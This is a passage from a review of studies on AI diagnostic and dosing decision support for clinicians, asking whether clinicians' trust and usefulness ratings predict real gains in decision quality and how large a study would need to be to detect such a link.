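A Korean trial, *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2025), measured trust and the quality of diagnoses in the same physicians. The researchers recruited 118 residents and specialists who had worked in an emergency department in the previous three years, and randomly assigned them to diagnose with AI suggestions and the rationale for them, with suggestions alone, or without AI. The tool was Ask Avo, and two of the researchers were affiliated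 with AVOMD, the company that makes it.

Each physician read three vignettes, about sudden worsening of chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease and Crohn's disease (a bowel condition). For each vignette, they named three main diagnoses and three alternatives, and emergency medicine faculty rated how appropriate these were from 1 to 5. Physicians with AI agreed with its suggestions much more often than those without it. Their average appropriateness score was only slightly higher, at 4.07 against 3.99 (p = 0.046), equivalent to raising about one diagnosis in every 12 by one point.

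Even this small difference is uncertain. The reported standard errors imply that the analysis treated well over a thousand diagnoses as separate observations, although they came from 118 people judging the same three cases. Diagnoses by the same physician tend to be similar in quality, so an analysis that allowed for this would probably have given a higher p-value. The researchers also dropped 34 diagnoses, out of 665, on which the reviewers could not agree.

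In this trial, a large increase in acceptance came with very little improvement. Physicians without AI already scored almost 4 out of 5, which left limited room to do better. Faculty had checked the AI's suggestions beforehand and found that all of them matched clinical guidelines or were otherwise clinically valid. Because none of the advice was clearly wrong, the trial could not measure over-reliance. The researchers also chose the three conditions from those the tool already covered, so the tool might do worse on an ordinary mix of emergency patients.

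Ahn and colleagues used questionnaires to measure trust, acceptance, satisfaction with explanations and usability. Showing the references behind the AI's suggestions made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction, perceived information quality or willingness to accept them. The GutGPT interviews had suggested that citations increase trust. The two studies involved different tools and users, which may explain the different findings. People may also overestimate how much citations affect them, whereas the Korean trial measured the effect by comparing randomised groups.

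One of the trial's stated aims was to examine how physicians' adoption of the AI's suggestions related to the appropriateness of their diagnoses. The published results do not include this correlation, and Ahn and colleagues recommend that future research examine it. The results also do not include a comparison of trust ratings with diagnostic scores, which would have been a useful first step.

### Which studies could relate ratings to decision gain?

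Even the full Korean data could not show how much each physician gained from the AI, because each one worked either with it or without it, but not both. A correlation between trust and diagnostic score in the AI groups would partly reflect how skilled the physicians already were. Asking each physician to diagnose a few cases without the AI first would have made it possible to adjust for that skill.

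The stroke and MedSyn studies tested the same people with and without AI, so adding a short trust questionnaire to either would have made it possible to compare each person's trust with the change in their decisions. The stroke study would have been the better candidate because each of its 48 residents made 35 decisions before and after seeing the AI's output. Among the experiments compared here, only the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues is known to have collected both each person's opinion of the AI and their decisions with and without it.

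| Study | What participants rated | What researchers scored | Did they relate the two for the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Order of preference for the screens; the AI's estimated accuracy | Treatment decisions with and without AI | No, although they had the data for a rough comparison |
| Sayin and colleagues (2026) | Nothing mentioned in the abstract | Diagnoses with and without AI | No comparison reported |
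| *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Stroke Neuroimaging* | Confidence in their own diagnoses | Diagnoses before and after AI output | Partly: lower confidence predicted more changes of answer, but the abstract does not link it to improvement |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Confidence; the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use | Team accuracy, speed and teamwork; a later knowledge quiz | No, and all the chatbot teams were equally accurate |
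| Chan and colleagues | Trust, ease of use and intention to use AI | Knowledge quiz | No, and the preliminary results include no decision scores |
| Rajashekar and colleagues | Usability; opinions in interviews | Number and length of questions to the chatbot | No decision scores reported |
| Ahn and colleagues | Trust, acceptance, satisfaction and usability | Appropriateness of diagnoses; agreement with the AI | No, although relating adoption to appropriateness was a stated aim |

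## Whether explanations that doctors call useful change their decisions

The effect of an explanation is easier to measure than the effect of a whole tool, because researchers can show doctors the same AI advice with and without the explanation. They can then check whether the explanation changes decisions more among doctors who call it useful. The most direct tests involved sepsis in intensive care, where decisions are urgent but rarely as rushed as in a trauma room. The other evidence comes from outside emergency care, in studies of remote screening for strep throat, long-term kidney disease and pregnancy, and in experiments with members of the public.

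### Sepsis doses with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor assessed 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. For some patients, the doctors had only the clinical data. For others, they also saw one of three things: the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose recommended by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, and the condition for each patient varied between doctors.

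The AI had learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It sorted patients into 750 groups by their condition and recommended doses for each group. The explanation was a simple form of feature importance, which ranks the patient data that contributed most to an AI's output. It listed the five features closest to the average for the patient's group.

Such a list shows why the AI put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should get that dose. A reading that differed from the rest of the group's could be a good reason to reject the advice, but it would rank low on the list. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

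The researchers measured influence by calculating how far doses in each condition were from the doses that doctors without help gave the same patient, regardless of direction. If doctors without help gave 100 ml of fluid an hour, doses of 50 and 150 would both count as a shift of 50.

| What doctors saw besides the patient's data | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
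| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the advice's influence. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, with or without an explanation.

The shifts probably overstate how much the advice influenced doctors. Doctors often disagree about sepsis doses, so even two groups with identical information would show some shift when it is measured without regard to direction. The 70 ml/h shift among doctors who saw their peers' doses was not statistically distinguishable from no effect, and part of the 90 ml/h shift may be ordinary disagreement too. The results also don't show that doctors prefer an AI's advice to their colleagues', because the two sources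 suggested different doses.

The experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors' doses. It could not show whether that influence made treatment better or worse, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

### Which doctors followed the AI?

Before the experiment, the doctors answered four questions about their enthusiasm for AI, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. They compared this score with the difference between the dose a doctor chose and the dose the AI recommended. More enthusiastic doctors chose doses very slightly closer to the AI's (*r* = −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for vasopressor), but neither correlation was statistically significant. Enthusiasm explained less than 1% of the variation in this difference, a much weaker relationship than most studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues would suggest.

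Distance from the AI's dose is a crude measure, though. It depends heavily on the patient, because the researchers deliberately included some patients for whom the AI's doses were close to ordinary practice and some for whom they weren't. A doctor who would have chosen the same dose anyway also counts as following the AI. The p-values (0.075 and 0.092) are consistent with an analysis that treated the 516 doses of each drug, six per doctor, as separate data points, even though there were only 86 doctors whose attitudes could differ. An analysis that compared doctors and adjusted for the patients they saw might have given a different result.

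Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave an average rating of 1.97, and the others gave 2.22. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not stay closer to the doses the AI recommended with an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on using doctors' own reports to evaluate explanations.

As a group, however, the doctors were about right. They rated the explanations as not very useful, and the explanations did not make the advice more influential.

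The lack of correlation between individual ratings and doses is harder to interpret, because a useful explanation need not make a doctor follow the AI. Suppose two doctors both rate the explanation 5 out of 5. One saw that the AI had used readings she also considered important, so she took its dose. The other saw that it had used readings that made no sense for her patient, so she kept her own. Across many such doctors, usefulness ratings would not correlate with distance from the AI's dose, even if every rating were accurate.

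A better test would compare each doctor's rating with how much the explanation changed that doctor's response to the advice. The experiment was poorly suited to this because each doctor saw only about three patients with the AI's dose alone and three with both the dose and the explanation.

Doctors can also follow part of a recommendation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin, 2023) describes 24 intensive care clinicians who made sepsis decisions with an AI. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed some parts of its advice and rejected or delayed others. For example, a doctor who gives the recommended fluid now but waits an hour to start the vasopressor has used the advice, although her vasopressor dose would count as disagreement.

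### What doctors looked at when the advice was unsafe

Many people hope that explanations will help doctors notice bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether doctors use explanations this way in the mock intensive care ward used by Festor and colleagues, where doctors said they would stop most of the unsafe recommendations. The analysis covered where 19 of the 38 doctors looked, because the eye-tracking glasses did not work reliably for the others.

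The screen showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations together. One explanation described the AI's estimate of how much better its dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the expected change in the patient's risk of death. The third listed the five most important features, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The study probably had too few doctors to detect a difference of this kind, according to the researchers' calculation. Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors did not look significantly more at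 the vital-signs monitor or the patient's chart after unsafe advice.

The doctors may have hardly needed an explanation to recognise the danger, because they had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses. The unsafe advice was also deliberately extreme, which made this an easier test than borderline advice would be.

Clinicians' comments suggest that they would use explanations more selectively. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open an explanation only after disagreeing with the AI's risk estimate. One senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that a plausible explanation would prompt a rethink. The eye-tracking results do not clearly support these comments, but they don't refute them, because the explanations in the mock ward were always visible and doctors did not have to choose to open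 them.

For a given patient in the mock ward, the researchers showed the same explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. This kept the experiment simple, since varying the quality of the explanations would have required more conditions. But it also meant that even a doctor who studied the explanations carefully would have found no clue in them that the dose was wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence about explanations that expose a fault in the AI's reasoning.

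These doctors thought much more highly of the explanations than the doctors in the earlier experiment had. They rated them 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, with only the list of past cases scoring much lower, at 1.4. Doctors who rated an explanation as more useful did not look at it more, for any of the four types. However, how much doctors look at an explanation is a poor measure of its usefulness. They looked at the list of past cases about six times as much as its size in their field of view would predict, compared with about three times for the list of important features. The list of past cases contained more text, so it probably took longer to read. A doctor can also spend a long time on an explanation because it is confusing.

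The doctors' answers about stopping the AI gave a more favourable picture than their prescriptions did. Festor and colleagues recorded doses before and after the advice and calculated how far each doctor moved towards it:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at 100 ml/h, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation, which gives an influence score of 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were far from normal practice. A doctor could therefore say that she would stop an AI from giving a dangerous dose and still move her own prescription towards it.

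In a hospital, other people might catch some of these changes, because the doctors who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. Requests for one rose from 40% of cases before the AI's advice appeared to 57% after unsafe advice. But colleagues can also make decisions worse. Two junior doctors went from stopping unsafe advice to accepting it when the researcher playing the nurse tried to talk them out of their decisions.

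### Lower trust but more agreement

In a study of strep throat, trust and agreement with the AI's advice moved in opposite directions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested 121 US clinicians who treat patients remotely, half of them physician assistants. The cases came from emergency departments, but the task was routine remote care, with no time pressure and little immediate danger.

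Each clinician first judged four patients using the Centor score, an established way to estimate the probability of strep throat from a patient's age, symptoms and signs. They then judged four others using a mock AI that gave a positive or negative diagnosis from a photograph of the throat. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see one kind of supporting information: the AI's accuracy figures, how much features such as pus and redness contributed to its diagnosis, or similar cases.

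| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Patients without strep referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI more than with the Centor score, but they trusted it significantly less when it came with accuracy figures or feature contributions. Gomez and colleagues suggest that clinicians trusted the Centor score because they knew it well and medical organisations endorse it.

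Part of the rise in agreement reflects a difference in how the two tools gave advice. For patients who had strep throat, the Centor score showed a probability of 11–17%, while the other tool showed a plain "positive". The researchers counted both as advice to diagnose the disease, so a clinician who correctly took 17% to mean that the patient probably didn't have strep throat was counted as disagreeing with the score. With the Centor score, clinicians identified only 10% of the patients who had the disease.

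When shown accuracy figures or feature contributions, clinicians trusted the AI less and more often referred patients without strep throat for a test. Their diagnoses alone would not have shown this difference. The clinicians may have accepted the AI's diagnosis as the best guess but doubted it enough to want confirmation.

The AI was always right, so clinicians were accurate whenever they agreed with it. Those whose explanations showed similar cases were more accurate than those whose explanations showed feature contributions (p = 0.004), but the groups' ratings of trust and understanding did not differ significantly. A clinic relying on these ratings would have had no good reason to choose the display that led to better decisions. Similar examples also led to better decisions in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

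The strep throat study included no wrong advice, so it could not show whether similar cases help clinicians reject wrong advice. It also could not show whether adding any of the supporting information was better than giving the diagnosis alone, because every clinician who used the AI saw some of that information.

### More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested AICare, an explanation-heavy tool that the participating clinicians viewed favorably. It charts how a patient's risk has changed over time, lists the most important risk factors and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, judged five cases with it and five without. They estimated either a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or the risk of premature birth. These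 decisions were important but not emergencies.

The sixteen participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 (p = 0.018). They also rated the tool's features 80 out of 100 for usefulness and found the work less demanding. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight participants, all from one hospital. Those eight made the right decision in 62.5% of cases without the tool (25 of 40) and 72.5% with it (29 of 40). This difference of four decisions could be due to chance (p = 0.619).

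Clinicians had reason for their rise in confidence if AICare really improved accuracy by 10 points. One chief physician said she used the tool to check whether her thinking was consistent with the data. But the clinicians did not learn the patients' outcomes during the study, so their confidence could rise just as easily when the tool supported a wrong judgement.

Clinicians' usefulness ratings may not match their gains in accuracy. Junior clinicians rated the features more useful than seniors did (85 against 76), but among those whose accuracy the researchers compared, the juniors' correct answers fell from 11 of 15 to 9 of 15 with the tool, while the seniors' rose from 14 of 25 to 20 of 25. Seniors reported more trust, scoring 5.37 out of 7 against the juniors' 4.94. A hospital trying to predict who would benefit would therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the usefulness and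 trust ratings. Neither change in accuracy was close to statistical significance, so these results are better treated as a reason to run a larger study than as evidence about junior doctors.

The seniors also examined the evidence more. In screen recordings of nine seniors and three juniors, seniors hovered over points on the risk chart more than three times as often as juniors did. Perhaps they found more to criticise because they looked more closely. If so, a lower usefulness rating could result from the kind of checking that protects patients.

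### Information about similar past cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, argue that doctors need to know how reliable an AI is on patients like the one in front of them. The paper draws on an experiment with 272 people, who made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on similar cases but did not report understanding the AI better. If the same were true of doctors, researchers who judged this information by asking doctors whether it helped them understand the AI would wrongly reject it.

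In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 US adults online, rather than doctors, and asked them to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as education and working hours. Four groups had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and a fifth group had none.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
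| AI suggestion | 79.0% |
| AI suggestion and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI suggestion and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI suggestion, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Information about similar people helped, but the AI's confidence score helped at least as much. The last group was right only 2.5 percentage points more often than the group that saw just the AI's suggestion, and by a rough calculation this difference could easily be due to chance.

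Gurney and colleagues describe the information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support a weaker claim. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information warned participants about half of them and was misleadingly reassuring about the rest. The table compares the odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its suggestion, for whom the figure would be 1:

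| | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

When the information was misleading, both displays made people more likely to follow wrong advice. Showing accuracy on similar people appeared to do less harm than showing a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that adopted either display would need to check how often the display makes doctors more confident in bad advice.

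Behzad and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how well participants said they understood the AI, whether they thought it knew its limitations, or whether they trusted its suggestions. They acknowledge that a larger sample and more detailed questions might have revealed some. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. But exposure alone can't explain why some groups with an AI did better than others, because they all judged the same number of cases and learned the right answer after each one. The displayed information probably mattered, even if people did not feel they understood the AI better.

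The original paper's appendix also relates trust to accuracy for the same people, which few studies do. Among participants who saw only the AI's suggestion, those who scored higher did not report significantly more or less trust, and the relationship was not significantly different in the other groups. The estimate is imprecise, since a score 10 percentage points higher could go with anything from about 15 points less trust to 6 points more on a 100-point scale. Nobody in these groups worked without the AI, so each person's score reflects their ability at the task as well as any improvement from the AI.

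### Could a real link have gone unnoticed?

Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that feature importance is a basic kind of explanation, and a better one might have had more effect on the doctors' doses. If the explanation changed nobody's dose, the doctors' ratings could not have predicted whose dose it would change. The 2023 experiment is good evidence that this explanation added little, but much weaker evidence that doctors can't tell when an explanation helps them.

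Better explanations can help people reject wrong advice, at least outside medicine. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 705 members of the public sort emails or bird photographs with an AI that was right in eight cases out of ten. For emails, people were right 81% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 83% when they also saw which features it had detected, not a significant difference. But on the emails that the AI got wrong, the explanation raised their accuracy from 55% to 68% (p = 0.047). If the experiment had measured only how closely people followed the AI, this improvement would have looked like a failure to persuade them. Across the two tasks, richer explanations helped only under certain conditions, such as when the features were easy to identify and people actively used the explanation.

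Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of sepsis care, thought AI information was unlikely to affect decisions that guidelines and hospital policy already determined. Showing what was unusual about a patient had more potential when decisions were harder. The explanation in the 2023 dosing experiment instead listed the ways in which the patient was typical.

The low ratings in the dosing experiment are a weaker objection, because they still varied enough for a correlation to be possible. Individual ratings typically differed from the average by about one point on the five-point scale. In the mock ward, the ratings were high and still had no detectable link with where doctors looked, although a sample of 19 doctors could reveal only a strong link.

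The questionnaires may also have been too crude. A single question about usefulness may be unreliable, which would weaken any correlation. Doctors' answers to it also don't show what the explanation was useful for, and a doctor might value one that helps her justify a decision to a colleague even if it never changes her mind. Rating scales did detect differences between conditions in the strep throat and AICare studies, so they are sensitive to some effects. But a scale can detect that a group feels more confident and still be too imprecise to show which members decide better.

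A fair test would use cases with known answers and explanations that differ depending on whether the advice is right or wrong. Doctors would judge some cases with the advice alone and others with the explanation added. Researchers could then compare each doctor's usefulness rating with how much the explanations increased that doctor's acceptance of right recommendations and rejection of wrong ones.

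## How much data it takes to detect a link

When researchers find no correlation between clinicians' ratings of an AI tool and how much the tool improves their decisions, there may be no link, or they may have measured the ratings or the improvement too poorly to detect one. Poor measurement is hard to rule out in simulated emergencies because each clinician usually judges only a few cases.

### Reliability and attenuation

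Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. A clinician's true gain is the average gain she would show over an unlimited number of comparable cases. A measure's reliability ranges from 0, when all the differences between clinicians' scores are due to chance, to 1, when they are all real.

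Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard formula for this effect, known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of rating × reliability of gain)

The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Each clinician made 6 decisions without AI, with an average accuracy of 55.8%, and 12 with recommendations, with an average accuracy of 64.4%. If these averages apply to everyone and each decision is independent, the standard error of one clinician's gain, which is its typical error from chance, is

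√(0.558 × 0.442 ÷ 6 + 0.644 × 0.356 ÷ 12) = 0.245, or about 25 percentage points

Nobody knows how much the clinicians' true gains varied. Suppose their standard deviation was 10 points, so that about two-thirds of clinicians gained between −1 and 19 points. The reliability of the measured gain would then be 10² ÷ (10² + 24.5²), or about 0.14, meaning that about 86% of the variation in measured gains would be due to chance.

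Trust questionnaires can be much more reliable than gain scores. Chan and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.92 for the five trust statements in the GutGPT study. If the true correlation between trust and gain is 0.5 and the gain scores have a reliability of 0.14, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.92 × 0.14), or about 0.18.

To give a p-value below 0.05, a correlation must reach about 0.34 with 34 clinicians, or about 0.75 with seven, the number in the MedSyn study. An experiment with 34 clinicians would detect the expected correlation of 0.18 only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five (80% power) would take about 240 clinicians.

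A null result from the trauma experiment would have ruled out almost nothing. If the 34 clinicians had shown a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would have run from −0.34 to 0.34. Correcting for attenuation widens this to about −0.93 to 0.93, so trust could still have strongly predicted either gain or harm. For a similar reason, the lack of correlation between usefulness ratings and doses in the sepsis experiment is weak evidence against a link.

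A significant correlation would also need careful interpretation. It would have to be at least 0.34, nearly twice the expected value, so it would appear only if chance inflated the estimate. Correcting 0.34 for attenuation would give a true correlation of 0.94, which is hard to believe.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is how much true gains vary. This table keeps the trauma experiment's 6 and 12 decisions and the trust reliability of 0.92:

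| Standard deviation of true gains | Reliability of gain | Observed r if true r is 0.5 | Clinicians needed if true r is 0.5 | Clinicians needed if true r is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.04 | 0.10 | about 850 | about 2,400 |
| 10 points | 0.14 | 0.18 | about 240 | about 660 |
| 15 points | 0.27 | 0.25 | about 120 | about 350 |
| 20 points | 0.40 | 0.30 | about 80 | about 240 |

Ten points may be too high. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI. The middle half of the radiologists differed by only 1.9 percentage points in how much the AI improved their sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities they identified. But that figure is an average over 15 kinds of finding, and gains on a single difficult decision probably vary more.

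A true correlation of 0.5 is also optimistic. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) cites an analysis of 708 correlations from research on personality and behaviour. Fewer than 3% were 0.5 or more, and three-quarters were 0.29 or less. Those were observed correlations, so the true ones were probably somewhat higher.

The trust score's reliability may also be below 0.92. That estimate has a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.98, and it measures how consistently people answered the five statements on one occasion, not whether they would give similar answers a week later. A single question about trust would probably be less reliable. If its reliability were 0.5, the study would need about 440 clinicians instead of 240.

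More decisions per clinician reduce the number of clinicians needed. This table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points and a true correlation of 0.5:

| Decisions without AI / with AI | Standard error of one clinician's gain | Reliability of gain | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 12 | 25 points | 0.14 | about 240 |
| 30 / 30 | 13 points | 0.39 | about 90 |
| 60 / 60 | 9 points | 0.56 | about 60 |
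| 110 / 110 | 7 points | 0.70 | about 50 |

A reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing individuals, therefore takes about 110 decisions in each condition. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned laboratory tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each, but those trials take only seconds. At the pace of the trauma experiment, with two decisions in a case lasting up to two minutes, the 220 decisions across the two conditions would take each clinician more than three and a half hours. Sixty decisions would take about an hour, so the second row of the table is the most practical.

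Recruiting ninety clinicians is achievable. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies with a median of 86 participants. But they only accepted studies with at least 30 participants and excluded 222 for having too few, so the typical study in the field is probably much smaller.

### Why a clear average gain doesn't help

The trauma experiment could detect an average improvement because chance errors largely cancel out across a group. An error of 25 points for one clinician becomes about 4 points in the average of 34 clinicians. That is small enough to detect a gain of 8.6 points, but it doesn't make the estimate of any individual's gain more precise.

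Hedge and colleagues found the same problem in some of psychology's most dependable experiments. In one, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, and nearly every study finds that they respond more slowly when the arrows around it point the other way. Yet when the researchers tested 47 students twice, three weeks apart, the reliability of this delay was only 0.40, even with 240 trials in each condition. The reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66. Subtracting one reaction time from the other removed much of what distinguished the students, such as their general speed, but kept the measurement error from both.

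Decision gain is also a difference between two scores, so it has the same weakness. An average gain is easiest to detect when everyone gains about the same amount, but a correlation can be detected only if people's gains differ. Krajcsi therefore recommends using a more varied group and more trials to study correlations. For a trauma study, this could mean recruiting both first-year residents and senior surgeons, although mixing the two groups can itself create a misleading correlation.

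### Ways to get a misleading correlation

Researchers who study trust need to account for clinicians' skill, but comparing clinicians' gain with their accuracy on the same unaided cases can produce a correlation from chance alone. A clinician who is unlucky on her unaided cases gets a low starting score and, for the same reason, a large apparent gain. If all the trauma clinicians had been equally skilled and had truly gained the same amount, their unaided accuracy and measured gain would still have had a correlation of about −0.83, with 6 unaided and 12 aided decisions each.

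In the radiology data, when Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure unaided error and gain from the AI, each extra point of error appeared to bring 0.36 points more benefit (p < 0.001). When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before didn't reliably predict gains either.

Extreme individual results need similar caution. If the reliability of gain is 0.14 and a trauma clinician appears to gain 40 points, the best estimate of her true gain is about 13 points, because only 14% of her difference from the average gain is likely to be real. Yu and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's gain towards the average in this way before comparing those who benefited more with those who benefited less.

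The timing of ratings can also create a correlation. Mastrianni and colleagues asked for rankings only after the last case, so participants' impressions of how well they had done could have influenced their opinion of the AI. If a clinician happened to get easier cases with the AI, both her score and her rating could rise. That would violate the attenuation formula's assumption that errors in the two measures are unrelated.

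A lack of feedback can hide a link between ratings and gains. None of the studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues gave participants feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments and finds tentative signs that people and AI work together better when people learn the outcomes. When people received feedback, AI explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone, but without feedback they were associated with worse results. If a study without feedback finds no link between ratings and gains, that finding may therefore not apply to clinicians who regularly learn what happened to their patients.

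Differences in case difficulty matter more for individuals than for groups. Participants in the trauma experiment did much worse on borderline decisions. If one more of a clinician's six unaided decisions were borderline, her expected unaided accuracy would fall by about 5 points and her apparent gain from AI would rise by the same amount. Rotating cases between conditions balances this out in the group average, but each clinician's gain still depends partly on which cases she happened to see without AI.

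Over-reliance is almost impossible to measure for one person who sees only a few wrong recommendations. Each trauma clinician saw about two on average, and fewer than one contradicted an answer that she had already got right. If a clinician switches to the AI's wrong answer in 20% of such cases, an estimate of that rate from ten cases would still have a standard error of 13 percentage points. If she is right 55% of the time alone, she would need to see about 18 wrong recommendations to get those ten cases, and an AI that is right three times in four would need 72 cases to produce 18 errors.

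Those rare errors can greatly affect clinicians' accuracy. In the radiology study, the AI's probability estimates were usually within 20 points of the reference answer, and these estimates reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, radiologists' errors grew by 17 points. A study with few serious AI mistakes could find that trusting clinicians benefit more, simply because it included few cases where trusting the AI would make their decisions worse.

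Comparing groups doesn't avoid these problems. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that unreliable measurement shrinks differences between groups as well as correlations between individuals. Splitting clinicians into high-trust and low-trust halves also discards information. If scores follow a bell curve, the split lowers an expected correlation of 0.18 to about 0.14 and raises the number of clinicians needed from about 240 to 370.

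Differences between groups can also produce a link that doesn't exist within either group. Suppose residents, on average, rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and gain 12 points, while senior doctors rate it at 3 and gain 2. Trust will predict gain in the combined data even if it predicts nothing among residents or among seniors. In that case, a hospital that used trust ratings to choose which residents should have the tool would do no better than choosing at random.

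### A better study

A study of transfusion decisions could avoid most of these problems with about 90 clinicians, each making 30 decisions with AI and 30 without. Participants would first try the tool on a few practice cases, then rate their trust in it and how useful and robust they found each feature. Researchers would use these early ratings to predict gains on later cases. Participants would rate the tool again at the end, before learning their scores, to show whether experience had changed their opinions. Giving half of them feedback during the task would show whether feedback makes the second ratings more accurate.

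Researchers would match cases for difficulty and randomly assign each clinician to see them with no AI, the summary alone, or the summary with a recommendation. Across clinicians, every case would appear in all three conditions. The precision in the table requires each clinician to make all 30 decisions with AI using the same display, so testing both displays on the same clinicians would require 30 decisions per display from each of them.

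The researchers would also need to know which recommendations were wrong, and to include wrong advice on both easy and borderline cases. If they showed some clinicians correct advice on a case and others wrong advice on the same case, they could separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case, which was hard to do in the trauma experiment.

On some of the cases with recommendations, clinicians would answer before seeing the advice, so that researchers could score good and bad switches separately. This can also measure the effect of advice much more precisely. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the dermatologists changed so few answers that the standard error of one doctor's gain over 24 pictures was only about 4 points. It would have been about 14 points if the study had compared 24 pictures with AI to 24 different ones without it. Reliability improves less than these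 figures suggest, because true gains also differ less between doctors who rarely change their answers. First answers can't replace cases without AI, because an AI summary may improve the first answer itself.

A multilevel model, which estimates differences between clinicians and between cases at the same time, can then test the link. For clinician *i* and case *j*:

log odds of a correct decision = β₀ + β₁AIᵢⱼ + β₂Trustᵢ + β₃(AIᵢⱼ × Trustᵢ) + uᵢ + vᵢAIᵢⱼ + wⱼ

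AIᵢⱼ is 1 if clinician i had the AI for case j and 0 if not. Trustᵢ is clinician i's early trust rating, measured in standard deviations from the average. The model allows for differences in clinicians' skill (uᵢ), in gains from the AI that trust doesn't explain (vᵢ), and in the difficulty of cases (wⱼ). β₁ is the AI's effect for a clinician with average trust, and β₂ is the relationship between trust and accuracy without AI. The trust-by-AI interaction, β₃, is positive if clinicians with more trust gain more from the AI.

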